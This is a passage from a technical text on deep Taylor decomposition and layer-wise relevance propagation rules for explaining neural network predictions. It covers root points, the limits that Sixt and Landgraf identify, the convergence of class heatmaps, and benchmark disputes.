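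For pixels with a lowest value $l_i \le 0$ and a highest value $h_i \ge 0$, the box rule searches towards the image that suppresses the neuron most. In that image, pixels with positive weights have their lowest value and pixels with negative weights their highest. Write $s_{ij}$ for the amount by which a pixel's actual contribution exceeds its contribution in that image. The neuron divides its relevance in proportion to these amounts:

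$$s_{ij} = (x_i - l_i)\, w_{ij}^+ + (x_i - h_i)\, w_{ij}^-, \qquad R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{s_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} s_{i'j}}\, R_j$$

No pixel can be below its minimum or above its maximum, so none of the shares is negative.

LRP-0 comes from searching for a root towards the origin, with $v_i = x_i$. The denominator of the resulting formula contains the contributions but not the bias, so the derivation supports the version of LRP-0 that conserves relevance exactly. If the neuron worked by hand, with inputs 2 and 1 and weights 1 and −1, has a bias of −0.5, its output is 0.5 and the root is halfway to the origin, at (1, 0.5). The relevances are then 1 and −0.5, which add up to the output. The version with the bias in the denominator gives 2 and −1, which add up to 1 instead of 0.5.

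Montavon and colleagues required biases of zero or less so that the origin is always a root of the model network. *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* objects that a score of zero at the origin is not enough. With negative biases, every neuron is off at the origin and all the slopes are zero, so an expansion there would assign no relevance to any input. The search along a line avoids this in the one-layer case because it stops at the kink.

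The condition on the biases is still needed to guarantee that the searches for z-plus, the box rule and LRP-0 find a root. For example, if the neuron has a bias of 0.5 and inputs of 2 and 0, the z-plus search passes no root before it ends at the origin, where the output is still 0.5. The w-squared search doesn't need the condition, because a line along the weights always crosses the kink, but the crossing may lie outside the range of possible inputs.

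### The root points of the neuron worked by hand

Without a bias, the neuron's contributions are 2 and −1, so its output is 1. Its pre-activation is zero wherever the two inputs are equal, so every root in the table has equal coordinates. The box rule here assumes inputs range from 0 to 2.

| Rule | Reference point | First input | Second input |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | (0, 0) | 2 | −1 |
| Epsilon-rule, $\varepsilon = 0.25$ | (0.4, 0.2), not a root | 1.6 | −0.8 |
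| Gamma-rule, $\gamma = 1$ | (0.67, 0.67) | 1.33 | −0.33 |
| z-plus rule | (1, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Box rule | (1.33, 1.33) | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| w-squared rule | (1.5, 1.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Readers can check a row by subtracting the reference point from (2, 1) and multiplying each difference by its weight. For the w-squared rule, the differences are 0.5 and −0.5, and multiplying them by the weights 1 and −1 gives 0.5 and 0.5.

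Two rules give the second input positive relevance even though its weight is negative, because relevance measures a difference from the root point. The second input is 1.5 at the w-squared root but its actual value is 1, so it suppresses the neuron less than it would at the root. This difference accounts for half of the output. Under LRP-0 the reference value is 0, so the same input counts as evidence against the output. Neither value is wrong, but readers need to know the reference point to interpret a positive value.

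The rows for the epsilon-rule and the gamma-rule follow the later account by Samek and colleagues. For the gamma-rule, the search direction is the input, with the components that have positive weights multiplied by $1 + \gamma$. The epsilon-rule expands the neuron at a scaled-down copy of the input, where the output is still 0.2, which is the relevance that $\varepsilon$ absorbs. Samek and colleagues derive the alpha-beta rule this way only in the case where it coincides with z-plus.

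They also use the reference point to explain why LRP-0 gives noisy heatmaps in deep networks. LRP-0's reference point is the origin, which is far from the data, so the difference between the two includes much that is irrelevant to the prediction. In this example, the reference point is 2.24 units from the input for LRP-0, 1 for z-plus and 0.71 for w-squared. But distance can't be the only criterion, since the nearest point belongs to w-squared, whose shares ignore the input values. The range of possible inputs doesn't determine the choice either, because every reference point in the table has non-negative coordinates and so could be the output of a ReLU layer.

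A further requirement, consistency, singles out the z-plus, w-squared and box rules. Montavon and colleagues call a heatmap consistent if it conserves relevance and contains no negative values, and they prove that these three rules produce consistent heatmaps for the model network. They say that the ban on negative values assumes the model contains no contradictory evidence. The neuron above violates this assumption, because removing its second input would double its output.

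### The scaling property

LRP-0 has a separate justification that applies to a whole network. It rests on the scaling property mentioned earlier, that multiplying the input of a ReLU network without biases by any positive number $t$ multiplies its output by $t$. Each pre-activation in the first layer is multiplied by $t$, so no neuron switches on or off and every output of the layer is also multiplied by $t$. The same happens in each later layer, up to the score. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) proves the property this way, using the fact that a positive factor leaves every neuron on the same linear piece of its activation function.

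Montavon and colleagues, in their 2017 tutorial, use the input shrunk almost to zero as the root point for the whole network. The score there is almost zero and the remainder is exactly zero, so the relevances are those of gradient × input. To see why these add up to the score, differentiate $f(tx) = t f(x)$ with respect to $t$ and set $t = 1$:

$$\sum_i x_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} = f(x)$$

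The derivations of z-plus, w-squared and the box rule do not use positive homogeneity, the property that doubling a neuron's inputs doubles its output. The model network lacks this property when a bias is negative. For example, if a neuron's weighted inputs sum to 1 and its bias is −0.5, doubling the inputs raises its output from 0.5 to 1.5, not to 1.

A tanh neuron without a bias also lacks the property. Doubling its inputs raises its output only from 0.762 to 0.964. Gradient × input assigns its inputs relevances of 0.840 and −0.420, which add up to 0.420, 0.342 less than the output. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) calls such a shortfall an implicit bias because it contributes to the total as an explicit bias would, although the network has no such parameter.

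### The same expansion with other activation functions

The derivation and the scaling argument use four properties of ReLU. None of the other six activation functions compared earlier has all four.

| Property of ReLU | Where the argument uses it | Functions without it |
|---|---|---|
| Output is never negative | Only one possible set of hidden outputs has a sum of zero | Leaky ReLU, tanh, GELU, SiLU |
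| Output is exactly zero for negative pre-activations | Inactive neurons have no relevance to divide | Leaky ReLU, tanh, sigmoid, softplus, GELU, SiLU |
| Linear for positive pre-activations | The expansion has no remainder | Tanh, sigmoid, softplus, GELU, SiLU |
| Scaling, in networks without biases | One root point near the origin serves the whole network | Tanh, sigmoid, softplus, GELU, SiLU |

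Replacing ReLU with tanh, GELU or SiLU loses linearity, but the roots found for the neuron worked by hand remain roots because these functions are also zero at zero. Only the output and the slope at the root change. For any search direction, the shares add up to the pre-activation (1 in this example) times the slope at $z = 0$.

| Function | Slope at $z = 0$ | Sum of the shares | Actual output at $z = 1$ | Remainder |
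|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1, from the active side | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Tanh | 1 | 1 | 0.762 | −0.238 |
| GELU | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.841 | 0.341 |
| SiLU | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.731 | 0.231 |
| Softplus | no root | – | 1.313 | – |

For tanh, the expansion assigns almost a third more relevance than the neuron has. For GELU, it leaves about 40% of the output unassigned. The error persists for strongly activated neurons. At a pre-activation of 3, the shares of a tanh neuron add up to 3 although its output is only 0.995, and those of a GELU neuron add up to 1.5 although its output is 2.996. Softplus and sigmoid are positive everywhere, so they have no root to expand around. Leaky ReLU is the only mild case. It has a root at zero and is linear on each side, so the expansion is exact if the slope comes from the side on which the neuron is operating.

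Montavon and colleagues themselves use a smooth stand-in for ReLU at one point. Their claim that the nearest root gives non-negative relevance requires a differentiable function, and a footnote suggests a softplus that has been shifted down to pass through zero:

$$g_t(z) = \frac{1}{t} \ln\left(0.5 + 0.5\, e^{tz}\right)$$

As $t$ grows, this function approaches ReLU, but its slope at its root, zero, is 0.5 for every $t$. With $t = 10$, its output at $z = 1$ is 0.931, close to ReLU's, while the first-order term is only 0.5. The approximation therefore supports the claim about signs but not the one about conservation. Conservation is exact for ReLU only if its slope at zero is taken to be 1.

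LRP-0 still conserves relevance in a tanh neuron, because its formula rescales the shares to sum to the available relevance, whether or not the underlying expansion is accurate. In effect, it multiplies each contribution by the ratio $g(z)/z$ instead of by the slope at the root.

*Layer-Wise Modality Decomposition for Interpretable Multimodal Sensor Fusion* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2025) uses this ratio explicitly to separate the influence of cameras, radar and laser scanners on driving models. The method records each neuron's ratio of output to input in one forward pass, then treats the activation function as multiplication by that number. For ReLU the ratio is always 0 or 1. For other functions it still removes the remainder by construction, but it is no longer the slope at a root, so the Taylor argument doesn't justify it. Using the ratio also requires a function that is zero at zero.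 Softplus is not, and at a pre-activation of 0.01 its ratio is about 70.

### From one layer to many

In the model network, a hidden neuron's relevance equals its output. In a deeper network, it also depends on the layers above, so it is no longer a known, simple function of the layer below. Montavon and colleagues proposed two ways to supply such a function, which they call a relevance model.

The min-max model is a small additional network with the same one-layer structure, trained to predict the relevances. It has a negative bias that depends on the relevance in the layer above, which keeps its neurons inactive when no relevance comes from the upper layers. A user would have to train such a model for the network being explained, and conservation holds only to the extent that the model's predictions are accurate.

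The training-free model assumes that a neuron's relevance is its output times a positive constant:

$$R_k = a_k c_k = \max\Big(0, \sum_j a_j w_{jk} c_k + b_k c_k\Big)$$

This is again a ReLU neuron, with its weights and bias multiplied by $c_k$, so the one-layer derivation applies to it. The constant cancels out of the shares and the rules stay exactly as they were. If the neuron divides its relevance by the z-plus rule, the relevance of each neuron below also has the form $a_j c_j$, where

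$$c_j = \sum_k w_{jk}^+\, \frac{\max\left(0, \sum_{i} a_i w_{ik} + b_k\right)}{\sum_{i} a_i w_{ik}^+}\, c_k$$

and $i$ runs over the neurons in the same layer as $j$. The argument can then be repeated one layer down, and so on to the input. In the original version every layer uses z-plus except the lowest, which uses the box rule or w-squared. Samek and colleagues extend the argument to LRP-0, the epsilon-rule and the gamma-rule.

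The weak point is that $c_j$ depends on the activations, so it isn't constant. Montavon and colleagues argue in the tutorial that the activations' influence is small, "diluted by two nested sums". *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* replies that no single constant can hold for all inputs. At best, $c_j$ is roughly constant near the actual input if the root lies in the same linear region, which the procedure doesn't enforce.

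The factor can change a lot when few terms contribute to it, as a small example shows. Suppose that the inputs of the neuron worked by hand, 2 and 1, are the outputs of two ReLU neurons in a lower layer. Under z-plus, the first neuron receives all the relevance, which is 1, so its factor is 0.5. The model then predicts that its relevance will always be half its output, but its relevance is actually $\max(0, a_1 - a_2)$. If its output falls from 2 to 1 while the other neuron stays at 1, the model predicts a relevance of 0.5, but the true value is zero. In a wide layer, changes in many such terms may plausibly average out, but the argument puts no bound on the error.

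If both outputs shrink by the same proportion, the factor stays at exactly 0.5. This happens in a bias-free network when the search runs towards the origin, as it does for LRP-0. The z-plus search lowers only some inputs, so the factor is not guaranteed to stay at 0.5.

Pooling layers add another approximately constant factor. For max-pooling, which passes on only the largest of several outputs, the factor is the largest output divided by the sum of them all. With outputs of 3 and 1 it is 0.75, and it stays the same if they swap places or both double, but it falls to 0.5 if the smaller one rises to 3. For sum-pooling the factor is always 1, which is one reason the tutorial recommends sum-pooling or average-pooling.

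The tutorial's strongest argument for expanding neuron by neuron is that the heatmaps change smoothly. It considers a small ReLU network that computes the larger of two non-negative inputs:

$$f(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\max(0, x_1 - x_2) + \tfrac{1}{2}\max(0, x_2 - x_1) + \tfrac{1}{2}\max(0, x_1 + x_2)$$

Gradient × input gives all the relevance to the larger input. If the inputs change from (1.01, 1) to (1, 1.01), the relevances jump from (1.01, 0) to (0, 1.01), although the score stays the same. The z-plus rule gives (0.51, 0.5) and then (0.5, 0.51). A user comparing two nearly identical images would probably prefer this smaller change in relevance. However, the z-plus rule gives the smaller input nearly half the relevance, even though removing that input wouldn't change the score.

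Later work on other architectures kept the framework. For example, *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) presents it as the principle behind the propagation rules for transformers, whose layers also multiply signals together and apply softmax.

### Conservation and positivity on MNIST

Montavon and colleagues tested the one-layer derivation on a network built to satisfy its assumptions. Each image was 28 × 56 pixels and contained two MNIST digits side by side. The network was trained to output 100 if one of them was a 0, 1, 2 or 3, and 0 otherwise. Digits from 4 to 9 served as distractors. The network had 400 hidden ReLU neurons, and training kept all biases at zero or below. Pixel values ranged from −0.5 for black to 1.5 for white, and the box rule used the same limits.

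They compared four kinds of heatmap by plotting the summed relevance of each image against the network's output and counting how often pixels received negative values.

| Method | Conserves relevance? | Negative values? | Appearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared derivatives | no | none | unbalanced, with much relevance at the image border |
| Taylor expansion of the whole network | no, a large part is lost | few | selective but incomplete |
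| w-squared rule | yes | none | blurred and not fully aligned with the digit |
| Box rule | yes | none | blurred but complete and well aligned |

The expansion of the whole network used the nearest point at which the output fell below a tenth of its original value, so part of the lost relevance is the output that remained there.

The results for w-squared and the box rule confirm the proofs, but only an error in the code could have produced different results, because both formulas divide relevance into non-negative fractions that add up to 1. The heatmap that spreads the score evenly over all pixels would have passed the same two checks. How the heatmaps look is more informative, even though this was judged by eye. The w-squared heatmaps matched the strokes less well, probably because the rule ignores pixel values when it divides relevance.

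The relevance models were then tested on a deeper network. It summed the outputs of its 400 first-layer neurons in groups of four, fed the 100 sums into another 400 ReLU neurons, and added up their outputs. Squared derivatives and the expansion of the whole network now gave noisy heatmaps. The min-max model conserved relevance almost exactly and the training-free model exactly, and neither produced negative values. Their heatmaps looked about equally good, and similar to those for the one-layer network.

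Exact conservation is no evidence that the factor $c$ was nearly constant, because $c$ cancels out of the formula and the shares add up to the whole whether or not $c$ is constant. The similarity between the two sets of heatmaps is better evidence, because the min-max model doesn't assume a constant factor and a badly wrong assumption could have caused a visible difference. But this network had only two layers of ReLU neurons, and the approximation has to hold again at each additional layer.

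### Exceptions for CaffeNet and GoogLeNet

Montavon and colleagues also applied the training-free method to two image classifiers, CaffeNet and GoogLeNet, without changing or retraining them. They used the box rule in the first layer and the z-plus rule in all the others. Neither network fitted the theory, so the method needed two exceptions.

The derivation assumes that no bias is positive, but some of the biases were. Montavon and colleagues treated each positive bias as an additional neuron that receives relevance, by adding $\max(0, b_j)$ to the denominator. If the neuron in the worked example had a bias of 0.5, its output would be 1.5, of which its first input would receive 1.2 and the bias 0.3. The total relevance is still conserved when the biases are included, but the relevance of the pixels alone no longer adds up to the score.

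The networks also contained local renormalisation layers, which the backward pass skipped, passing the relevance through unchanged. This conserves relevance but isn't derived from a Taylor expansion of the normalisation step. The tutorial later advised users to train networks with biases of zero or less, which would remove the first exception for new networks but not for existing ones.

For these networks, the paper shows example images but no conservation plots. The heatmaps covered whole objects, such as both frogs in one picture, and mostly excluded the background. They were less successful with overlapping sheep against a background of the same colour and with a scooter in a busy street, where much of the relevance fell on the surroundings. In the heatmaps for GoogLeNet, the more accurate network, more relevance fell on the objects.

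The supplement compares these heatmaps with those from the 2015 rules. Deep Taylor heatmaps looked similar across all the networks, whereas the best settings for the older rules varied by network. The alpha-beta rule with $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$ worked well on CaffeNet but gave overly sparse heatmaps on GoogLeNet and a lot of negative relevance on MNIST. But the older rules produced sharper heatmaps, tended to assign less relevance to irrelevant parts of the image, and were less affected by the grid patterns that convolutional layers can leave. Montavon and colleagues could not explain these advantages and left the question to future work.

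## Tests of the derivation on ReLU networks, and the attempt with softplus

The derivation assumes a network with only ReLU neurons and no positive biases. CaffeNet and GoogLeNet do not meet these conditions, but Leon Sixt and Tim Landgraf showed in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* that the derivation has problems even in deep networks that do. They proved four propositions about expanding a network layer by layer and tested the first on a small network. They also considered replacing ReLU with softplus, which has no kink, but found that this creates a new problem.

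### Root points beyond the nearest kink

A first-order expansion of a ReLU network is exact if the root point lies in the same linear region as the input. Outside that region the slopes can be completely different, and nothing bounds the error. This restriction is serious in deep networks because the number of regions can grow exponentially with depth, leaving each one very small. Expanding one neuron at a time seems to avoid this problem, since a single neuron has only one kink.

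The first proposition of Sixt and Landgraf rules this out. Each step of the method expands a neuron's relevance, which depends on all the layers above and so has a kink wherever a neuron in those layers switches on or off. The root points for any layer must stay inside the linear region of the remaining network, from that layer up to the score.

A network with one input $x$ and two hidden neurons is enough to show the problem:

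$$h_1 = \max(0, x), \qquad h_2 = \max(0, x - 1), \qquad f = \max(0, h_1 - h_2)$$

The score equals $x$ between 0 and 1 and stays at 1 for larger $x$. At $x = 2$, the linear region is all $x$ above 1, and it contains no root because the score is 1 throughout. The z-plus rule nevertheless gives $h_1$ a relevance of 1, all of which goes to the input. This last step uses the root $x = 0$, which is on the other side of the kink at 1. Expanding the true relevance around that root would assign the input 2, twice the relevance available. The rule gives 1 only because the training-free model assumes that the relevance of $h_1$ is always half its output.

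A relevance of 1 is still sensible, because setting $x$ to zero removes the whole score. Gradient × input gives a relevance of 0 because small changes to $x$ have no effect. A root outside the linear region invalidates the derivation, but the resulting heatmap may still be reasonable.

### An experiment with random weights

To see how often this happens, Sixt and Landgraf built an untrained network with 10 inputs and three layers of 10 ReLU neurons, using random weights and biases of zero or less. They drew 1,000 random inputs for which the output exceeded 0.1, and computed the root points explicitly for LRP-0, the gamma-rule with $\gamma = 1$, the w-squared rule and z-plus. They then compared the gradients at each input and its root point, which must be equal if both points lie in the same linear region. Points in different regions can also have equal gradients, so this check can overstate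 the number of admissible roots but not understate it.

The theory requires all root points to pass, and none of the four rules achieved this. With the gamma-rule, only 38.70% of the root points had the same gradient as the input. In 13.85% of cases, the network had the same output at the root point as at the input, so the difference between the two points could not explain the output.

Sixt and Landgraf saw no need to train the network because one counterexample is enough to refute a general guarantee. But a test with random weights doesn't measure how often roots leave the region in a trained classifier, or how much this distorts its heatmaps. Sixt and Landgraf expect larger networks to do worse because those have more regions, which is plausible but which they did not measure.

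Their published pseudocode also differs from the derivation it is meant to test. Montavon and colleagues move along the search direction until the neuron's pre-activation reaches zero, whereas the pseudocode moves until the pre-activation has fallen by an amount equal to the neuron's relevance. The two distances are the same for the output neuron but generally not for neurons in lower layers. If the neuron worked by hand, with inputs 2 and 1, had a relevance of 2 instead of 1, the derivation would still put its z-plus root at (1, 1), but the pseudocode would put it at (0, 1), where the neuron is off. The shares are the same for both roots. The difference may explain why some roots failed the check, though the proposition doesn't depend on the experiment.

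*Effective Optimization of Root Selection Towards Improved Explanation of Deep Classifiers* (2024) starts from the finding that roots can lie outside the locally linear region, and optimises the choice of root.

### Fixed roots give the gradient, moving roots give anything

Even if every root were admissible, the result would depend on how the roots respond to the input. Suppose the upper part of a network gives neuron $k$ the relevance $R_k = c_k (a_k - \tilde{a}_k)$, where $c_k$ is the slope of the score with respect to the neuron's output and $\tilde{a}_k$ is the neuron's value at the root. Passing this relevance to the inputs requires its slope with respect to each of them:

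$$\frac{\partial R_k}{\partial x_i} = c_k \left( \frac{\partial a_k}{\partial x_i} - \frac{\partial \tilde{a}_k}{\partial x_i} \right)$$

If the root stays where it is when the input changes slightly, the second term is zero. The rest is the ordinary chain rule, and adding it up over all neurons gives the derivative of the score. Sixt and Landgraf's second proposition extends this to any number of layers. With locally constant roots, the relevance of an input is

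$$R_i = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\,(x_i - \tilde{x}_i)$$

plus any relevance that the input already has at the reference point. With the origin as the reference point and no relevance there, this is gradient × input.

The proposition extends the known equality of LRP-0 and gradient × input to every other choice of roots that stays constant within each linear region. Using one root per region would not make the explanation more stable than the gradient, as Montavon and colleagues wanted, although it would be a natural choice and would save computation by requiring only one search per region.

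This result does not apply to the z-plus rule, because the rule's roots change with the input. For the neuron worked by hand, the root is (1, 1) when the inputs are 2 and 1, and (1.5, 1.5) when the inputs are 2 and 1.5. Sixt and Landgraf's third proposition covers such cases. The relevance formula then includes how the root changes with the input, and the theory does not restrict that change, so in their words "any explanation could be justified".

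Much of this freedom already exists in a single neuron. The neuron worked by hand has a root wherever its two inputs are equal, such as (12, 12). Relative to this root, the inputs 2 and 1 receive relevances of −10 and 11. These add up to the output of 1, the neuron is linear all the way to the root, and a ReLU layer could produce both of the root's coordinates. Conservation requires only that the shares have the right sum, which still allows nearly every possible heatmap.

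This root is too far from the input for anyone to choose it in practice, but as we saw with the w-squared rule, distance alone is not enough to choose a rule.

### Softplus removes the regions and adds derivatives

Softplus seems to avoid the first of these problems. It is smooth, so a softplus network has no linear regions and the reference point can lie anywhere. One drawback is that a first-order expansion around a distant point may be inaccurate, and an accurate one could need a great many higher-order terms.

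Repeating the expansion causes another problem, which Sixt and Landgraf describe in their fourth proposition. The slope $c_k$ is constant within a linear region of a ReLU network, but in a softplus network it varies with the reference point. If the reference point moves with the input, the next expansion must therefore differentiate $c_k$ as well, which introduces a second derivative. Each further expansion differentiates the result again, so a network with $n$ layers has derivatives of order $n$.

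Take a single softplus neuron that receives $a = 2$, and let the reference point be half the input, $\tilde{a} = a/2 = 1$. The slope of softplus at 1 is 0.731 and its second derivative there is 0.197. The neuron assigns its input a relevance of $0.731 \times (2 - 1) = 0.731$. To pass this further down, the method needs the slope of the relevance with respect to $a$:

$$\frac{d}{da}\left[ g'\!\left(\tfrac{a}{2}\right) \tfrac{a}{2} \right] = \tfrac{1}{2}\, g'\!\left(\tfrac{a}{2}\right) + \tfrac{a}{4}\, g''\!\left(\tfrac{a}{2}\right) = 0.366 + 0.098$$

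For ReLU, the same calculation gives 0.5 with no second-derivative term, whereas for softplus that term already contributes about a fifth of the slope after one step.

Raising $t$ in Montavon and colleagues' shifted softplus $g_t$ makes the function sharper but does not solve this, because the derivatives of order $n$ near zero grow in proportion to $t^{n-1}$. Raising $t$ from 1 to 10, for example, increases the second derivative at zero from 0.25 to 2.5. Fixing the reference points would keep $c_k$ constant and so remove the extra terms, but the first-order expansion would still be inaccurate.

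Sixt and Landgraf say it is unclear how these chains of derivatives behave, and they did not test this on a softplus network. They note in their proof that the extra terms also appear in LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, and in transformers. LRP software applies the usual formulas to any network without computing these terms. The proposition therefore shows that the Taylor argument doesn't justify those formulas on smooth networks, but measurements are needed to tell whether the heatmaps are worse.

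### Why positive shares lose the class

The propositions concern how the rules are justified. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) had earlier found a fault in the heatmaps themselves. With z-plus and several related rules, the heatmap can be almost the same whichever class the user asks about.

The reason becomes visible if one writes each layer's shares as a matrix. Each column belongs to one upper neuron and lists the fractions of its relevance that go to the neurons below. The backward pass multiplies the relevances by one such matrix per layer. Under z-plus, no entry is negative and every column adds up to 1. Suppose each layer has two neurons and the same matrix $M$:

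$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.4 \\ 0.3 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}, \quad M^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.61 & 0.52 \\ 0.39 & 0.48 \end{pmatrix}, \quad M^3 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.583 & 0.556 \\ 0.417 & 0.444 \end{pmatrix}$$

The left column is the heatmap for the first class, and the right column is the heatmap for the second. In the top row, the two columns differ by 0.3 after one layer, 0.09 after two and 0.027 after three. After ten layers the difference is about six millionths, and both heatmaps are practically (0.571, 0.429). The columns get closer with every layer because each new column is a weighted average of the previous two.

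A matrix whose columns are all multiples of a single column has rank one. Once the product is close to this form, the layers above can change only the heatmap's overall magnitude or sign. Most software also rescales heatmaps for display, which removes differences in magnitude.

Negative shares can prevent the convergence. Suppose every neuron outputs 1 and receives its inputs with weights of 2 and −1, arranged so that each neuron has its positive weight in a different position. LRP-0 and the alpha-beta rule with $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$ then both give

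$$N = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad N^3 = \begin{pmatrix} 14 & -13 \\ -13 & 14 \end{pmatrix}$$

Now the difference between the classes triples with every layer. The heatmaps remain distinct, but they consist of large positive and negative values that nearly cancel.

Sixt and colleagues proved that an infinite product of non-negative matrices converges to rank one if the matrices approach a limit in which no column is zero and no two columns are orthogonal. Fully connected layers meet these conditions. Convolutional layers, which apply the same small filter at every position of an image, converge more slowly because each output depends on only a few neighbouring positions. If the filter covers only one position, convergence happens separately at each position.

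Real networks have finitely many layers, so the size of the effect has to be measured. Sixt and colleagues measured it on a small classifier and on two large ones, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, with 200 images each. They replaced the relevances at a chosen layer with random numbers, continued the backward pass from there, and checked how closely the results pointed in the same direction. On the two large networks, every method with its own propagation rules converged towards rank one except DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activation with its value for a reference input. This finding does not apply to LRP-0, which is equivalent to gradient × input.

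For a photograph explained on VGG-16, the z-plus heatmaps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost indistinguishable. After both were rescaled to the range from 0 to 1, their absolute differences summed to 0.000371. A few negative shares did not prevent this convergence. The alpha-beta rule still converged with $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, unlike in the example with two neurons, and on ResNet-50 it converged considerably even with $\alpha = 5$. Larger values of $\alpha$ stopped the convergence but made the heatmaps noisy.

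The best evidence for this account comes from DeepLIFT, which also separates positive from negative contributions but lets positive and negative relevance influence each other as they propagate backward through the network. When Sixt and colleagues removed this mixing, DeepLIFT converged like the other methods.

The argument applies to any network and any rule with non-negative shares, so a different activation function would not help. For consistency, Montavon and colleagues required that no values be negative, and this makes the heatmap insensitive to the class.

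### What randomisation tests can show

Sixt and colleagues also used a test that Adebayo and colleagues proposed in 2018. It replaces the network's trained weights with random ones, starting from the last layer, and recomputes the heatmap after each step. A heatmap that stays the same cannot depend on the layers that have changed. Randomizing the last layer sometimes only flipped the sign of the heatmap, so Sixt and colleagues compared the original with both the new heatmap and its inverse and kept the higher similarity. The z-plus rule and the other methods that converged failed the test.

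A high similarity score in this test doesn't by itself prove that a propagation rule ignores the upper layers. Most rules multiply by the activation of the lower neuron, so an inactive neuron receives no relevance. Randomizing the weights in the upper layers leaves the activations below them unchanged, so even a faithful heatmap would keep some of its structure. A low score proves even less, since a heatmap of pure noise would also score low if it changed with the weights.

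Comparing the heatmaps for cat and spaniel avoids the first difficulty because it leaves the network intact. The two classes have different scores, computed from different weights in the last layer, but their heatmaps are nearly identical.

### Different rules for different layers

The main practical reply is to choose a rule for each layer according to its function and position, instead of using a single rule for the whole network. *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* (Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) describes this shift. It uses z-plus or the equivalent alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers, and LRP-0 in the fully connected layers near the output. Heatmaps produced this way do change with the class. Montavon and colleagues had given related advice in their 2017 tutorial, which recommended keeping the number of fully connected layers small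 so that relevance would stay connected to the predicted concept.

The repair works because convolutional layers keep distant parts of an image mostly separate. Suppose a photograph has a cat on the left and a dog on the right. When the user asks about the cat, LRP-0 can send positive relevance to the left and negative relevance to the right, and the reverse for the dog. In the layers below, z-plus spreads each side's relevance over its pixels.

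Sixt and Landgraf object that the pattern within each part is still fixed. If the last convolutional layer has 8 × 8 positions, the layers above can strengthen, weaken or negate the heatmap in each of 64 squares, but they can't change the pattern inside a square. This may be enough to tell a cat from a dog beside it, but not to show which details of one animal's face are evidence for one breed and against another. The repair also depends on the architecture, because a network that mixes distant positions in every layer has no separate squares to adjust.

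### The dispute over CLEVR-XAI

Arras and colleagues (2022) offered evidence that z-plus works well after all. Their benchmark, CLEVR-XAI, pairs computer-generated scenes of simple objects with questions and records which object each question concerns. The heatmaps from the alpha-beta rule with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ closely matched the right objects. Arras and colleagues suggested that convergence to rank one might matter only in very deep networks.

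Sixt and Landgraf trained the same type of network on the underlying dataset and reached an accuracy of 93.47%, compared with the 93.3% that Arras and colleagues had reported. They then computed 1,000 heatmaps for the correct answer, for a wrong answer of the same kind (such as "cube" instead of "sphere"), and for the correct answer to a different question about the same image. Changing the question moved the relevance to other objects, but changing only the answer made no visible difference to the heatmap.

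The architecture explains both results. The network compares all pairs of positions in its 8 × 8 map of image features and attaches an encoding of the question to each pair. Training adjusts the image and question parts together, so positions that fit the question produce stronger activations. The z-plus rule assigns more relevance to strong activations, so it finds the right object without information from the layers that produce the answer.

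Both sides' findings can therefore be true. The benchmark measures whether a heatmap highlights the object in question, and z-plus does this well. Z-plus is less suited to showing why the network answered "sphere". Even if the evidence about an object's shape lies in the same pixels whichever answer is being explained, those pixels should count for "sphere" and against "cube", and a rule without negative shares can't express that. Sixt and Landgraf therefore warn that if someone retrained only the final layers for a new task, the heatmaps would stay the same and could not explain the new model.

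### Who chooses the rule

Deep Taylor decomposition does not determine which rule to use. Sixt and Landgraf contrast it with Shapley values, a way of dividing a joint payoff among players that four axioms determine uniquely. The theory has no comparable set of axioms. *Deep Taylor Decomposition of Neural Networks*, an early presentation of it, begins with a decomposition that seems right for single neurons, then adds restrictions on the input and further layers while changing the original decomposition as little as possible.

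A 2019 overview by Montavon and several of the same colleagues replaced the earlier recommendation of z-plus in nearly every layer with a combination of LRP-0, the epsilon-rule and the gamma-rule. It also advised users to inspect the network's layers and ask people which explanations they find easiest to understand. This advice is reasonable, but it leaves the choice of rules to the user.

More recent theory describes how the rules behave without deriving them from root points. Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025), in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, represent LRP as a product of matrices, much as Sixt and colleagues did, and ask how large the relevances can become. For the alpha-beta rule with $\alpha = 1 + \beta$ and a total relevance of 1 at the output, the positive relevances after $t$ layers add up to at most

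$$2^{t-1} (1 + \beta)^t$$

With $\beta = 1$ and three layers, the limit is 32, and the matrix $N^3$ above reaches 14. The limit doesn't depend on the weights or the activation function, whereas the corresponding bound for the gradient grows with the size of the weights. Binder and colleagues compare this difference to gradient clipping, which caps gradients during training. The limit is weak in deep networks, though, because with $\beta = 1$ it exceeds 500,000 after ten layers.

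The supplement to *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* also reports faithfulness tests on three image classifiers, averaged over 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The tests deleted the most relevant regions first, and results were worse when $\beta$ was too high or $\gamma$ too low. In an example heatmap for the class "tricycle" on one of the networks, $\gamma = 10$ was too low and $\gamma = 1000$ was suitable. Setting $\gamma = 1000$ almost eliminates the influence of negative contributions.

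These measurements favour settings close to those that Sixt and colleagues criticise. The two results are compatible because this kind of deletion test tracks the score of one class. In a photograph with one main object, a heatmap that marks the object will do well even if it would look the same for every other class. A rule with mostly positive shares may therefore be enough for a user who wants to see which parts of the image the network used as evidence, but explaining why it scored one class above another requires negative relevance, at least in the upper layers.

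## One architecture trained with different activation functions

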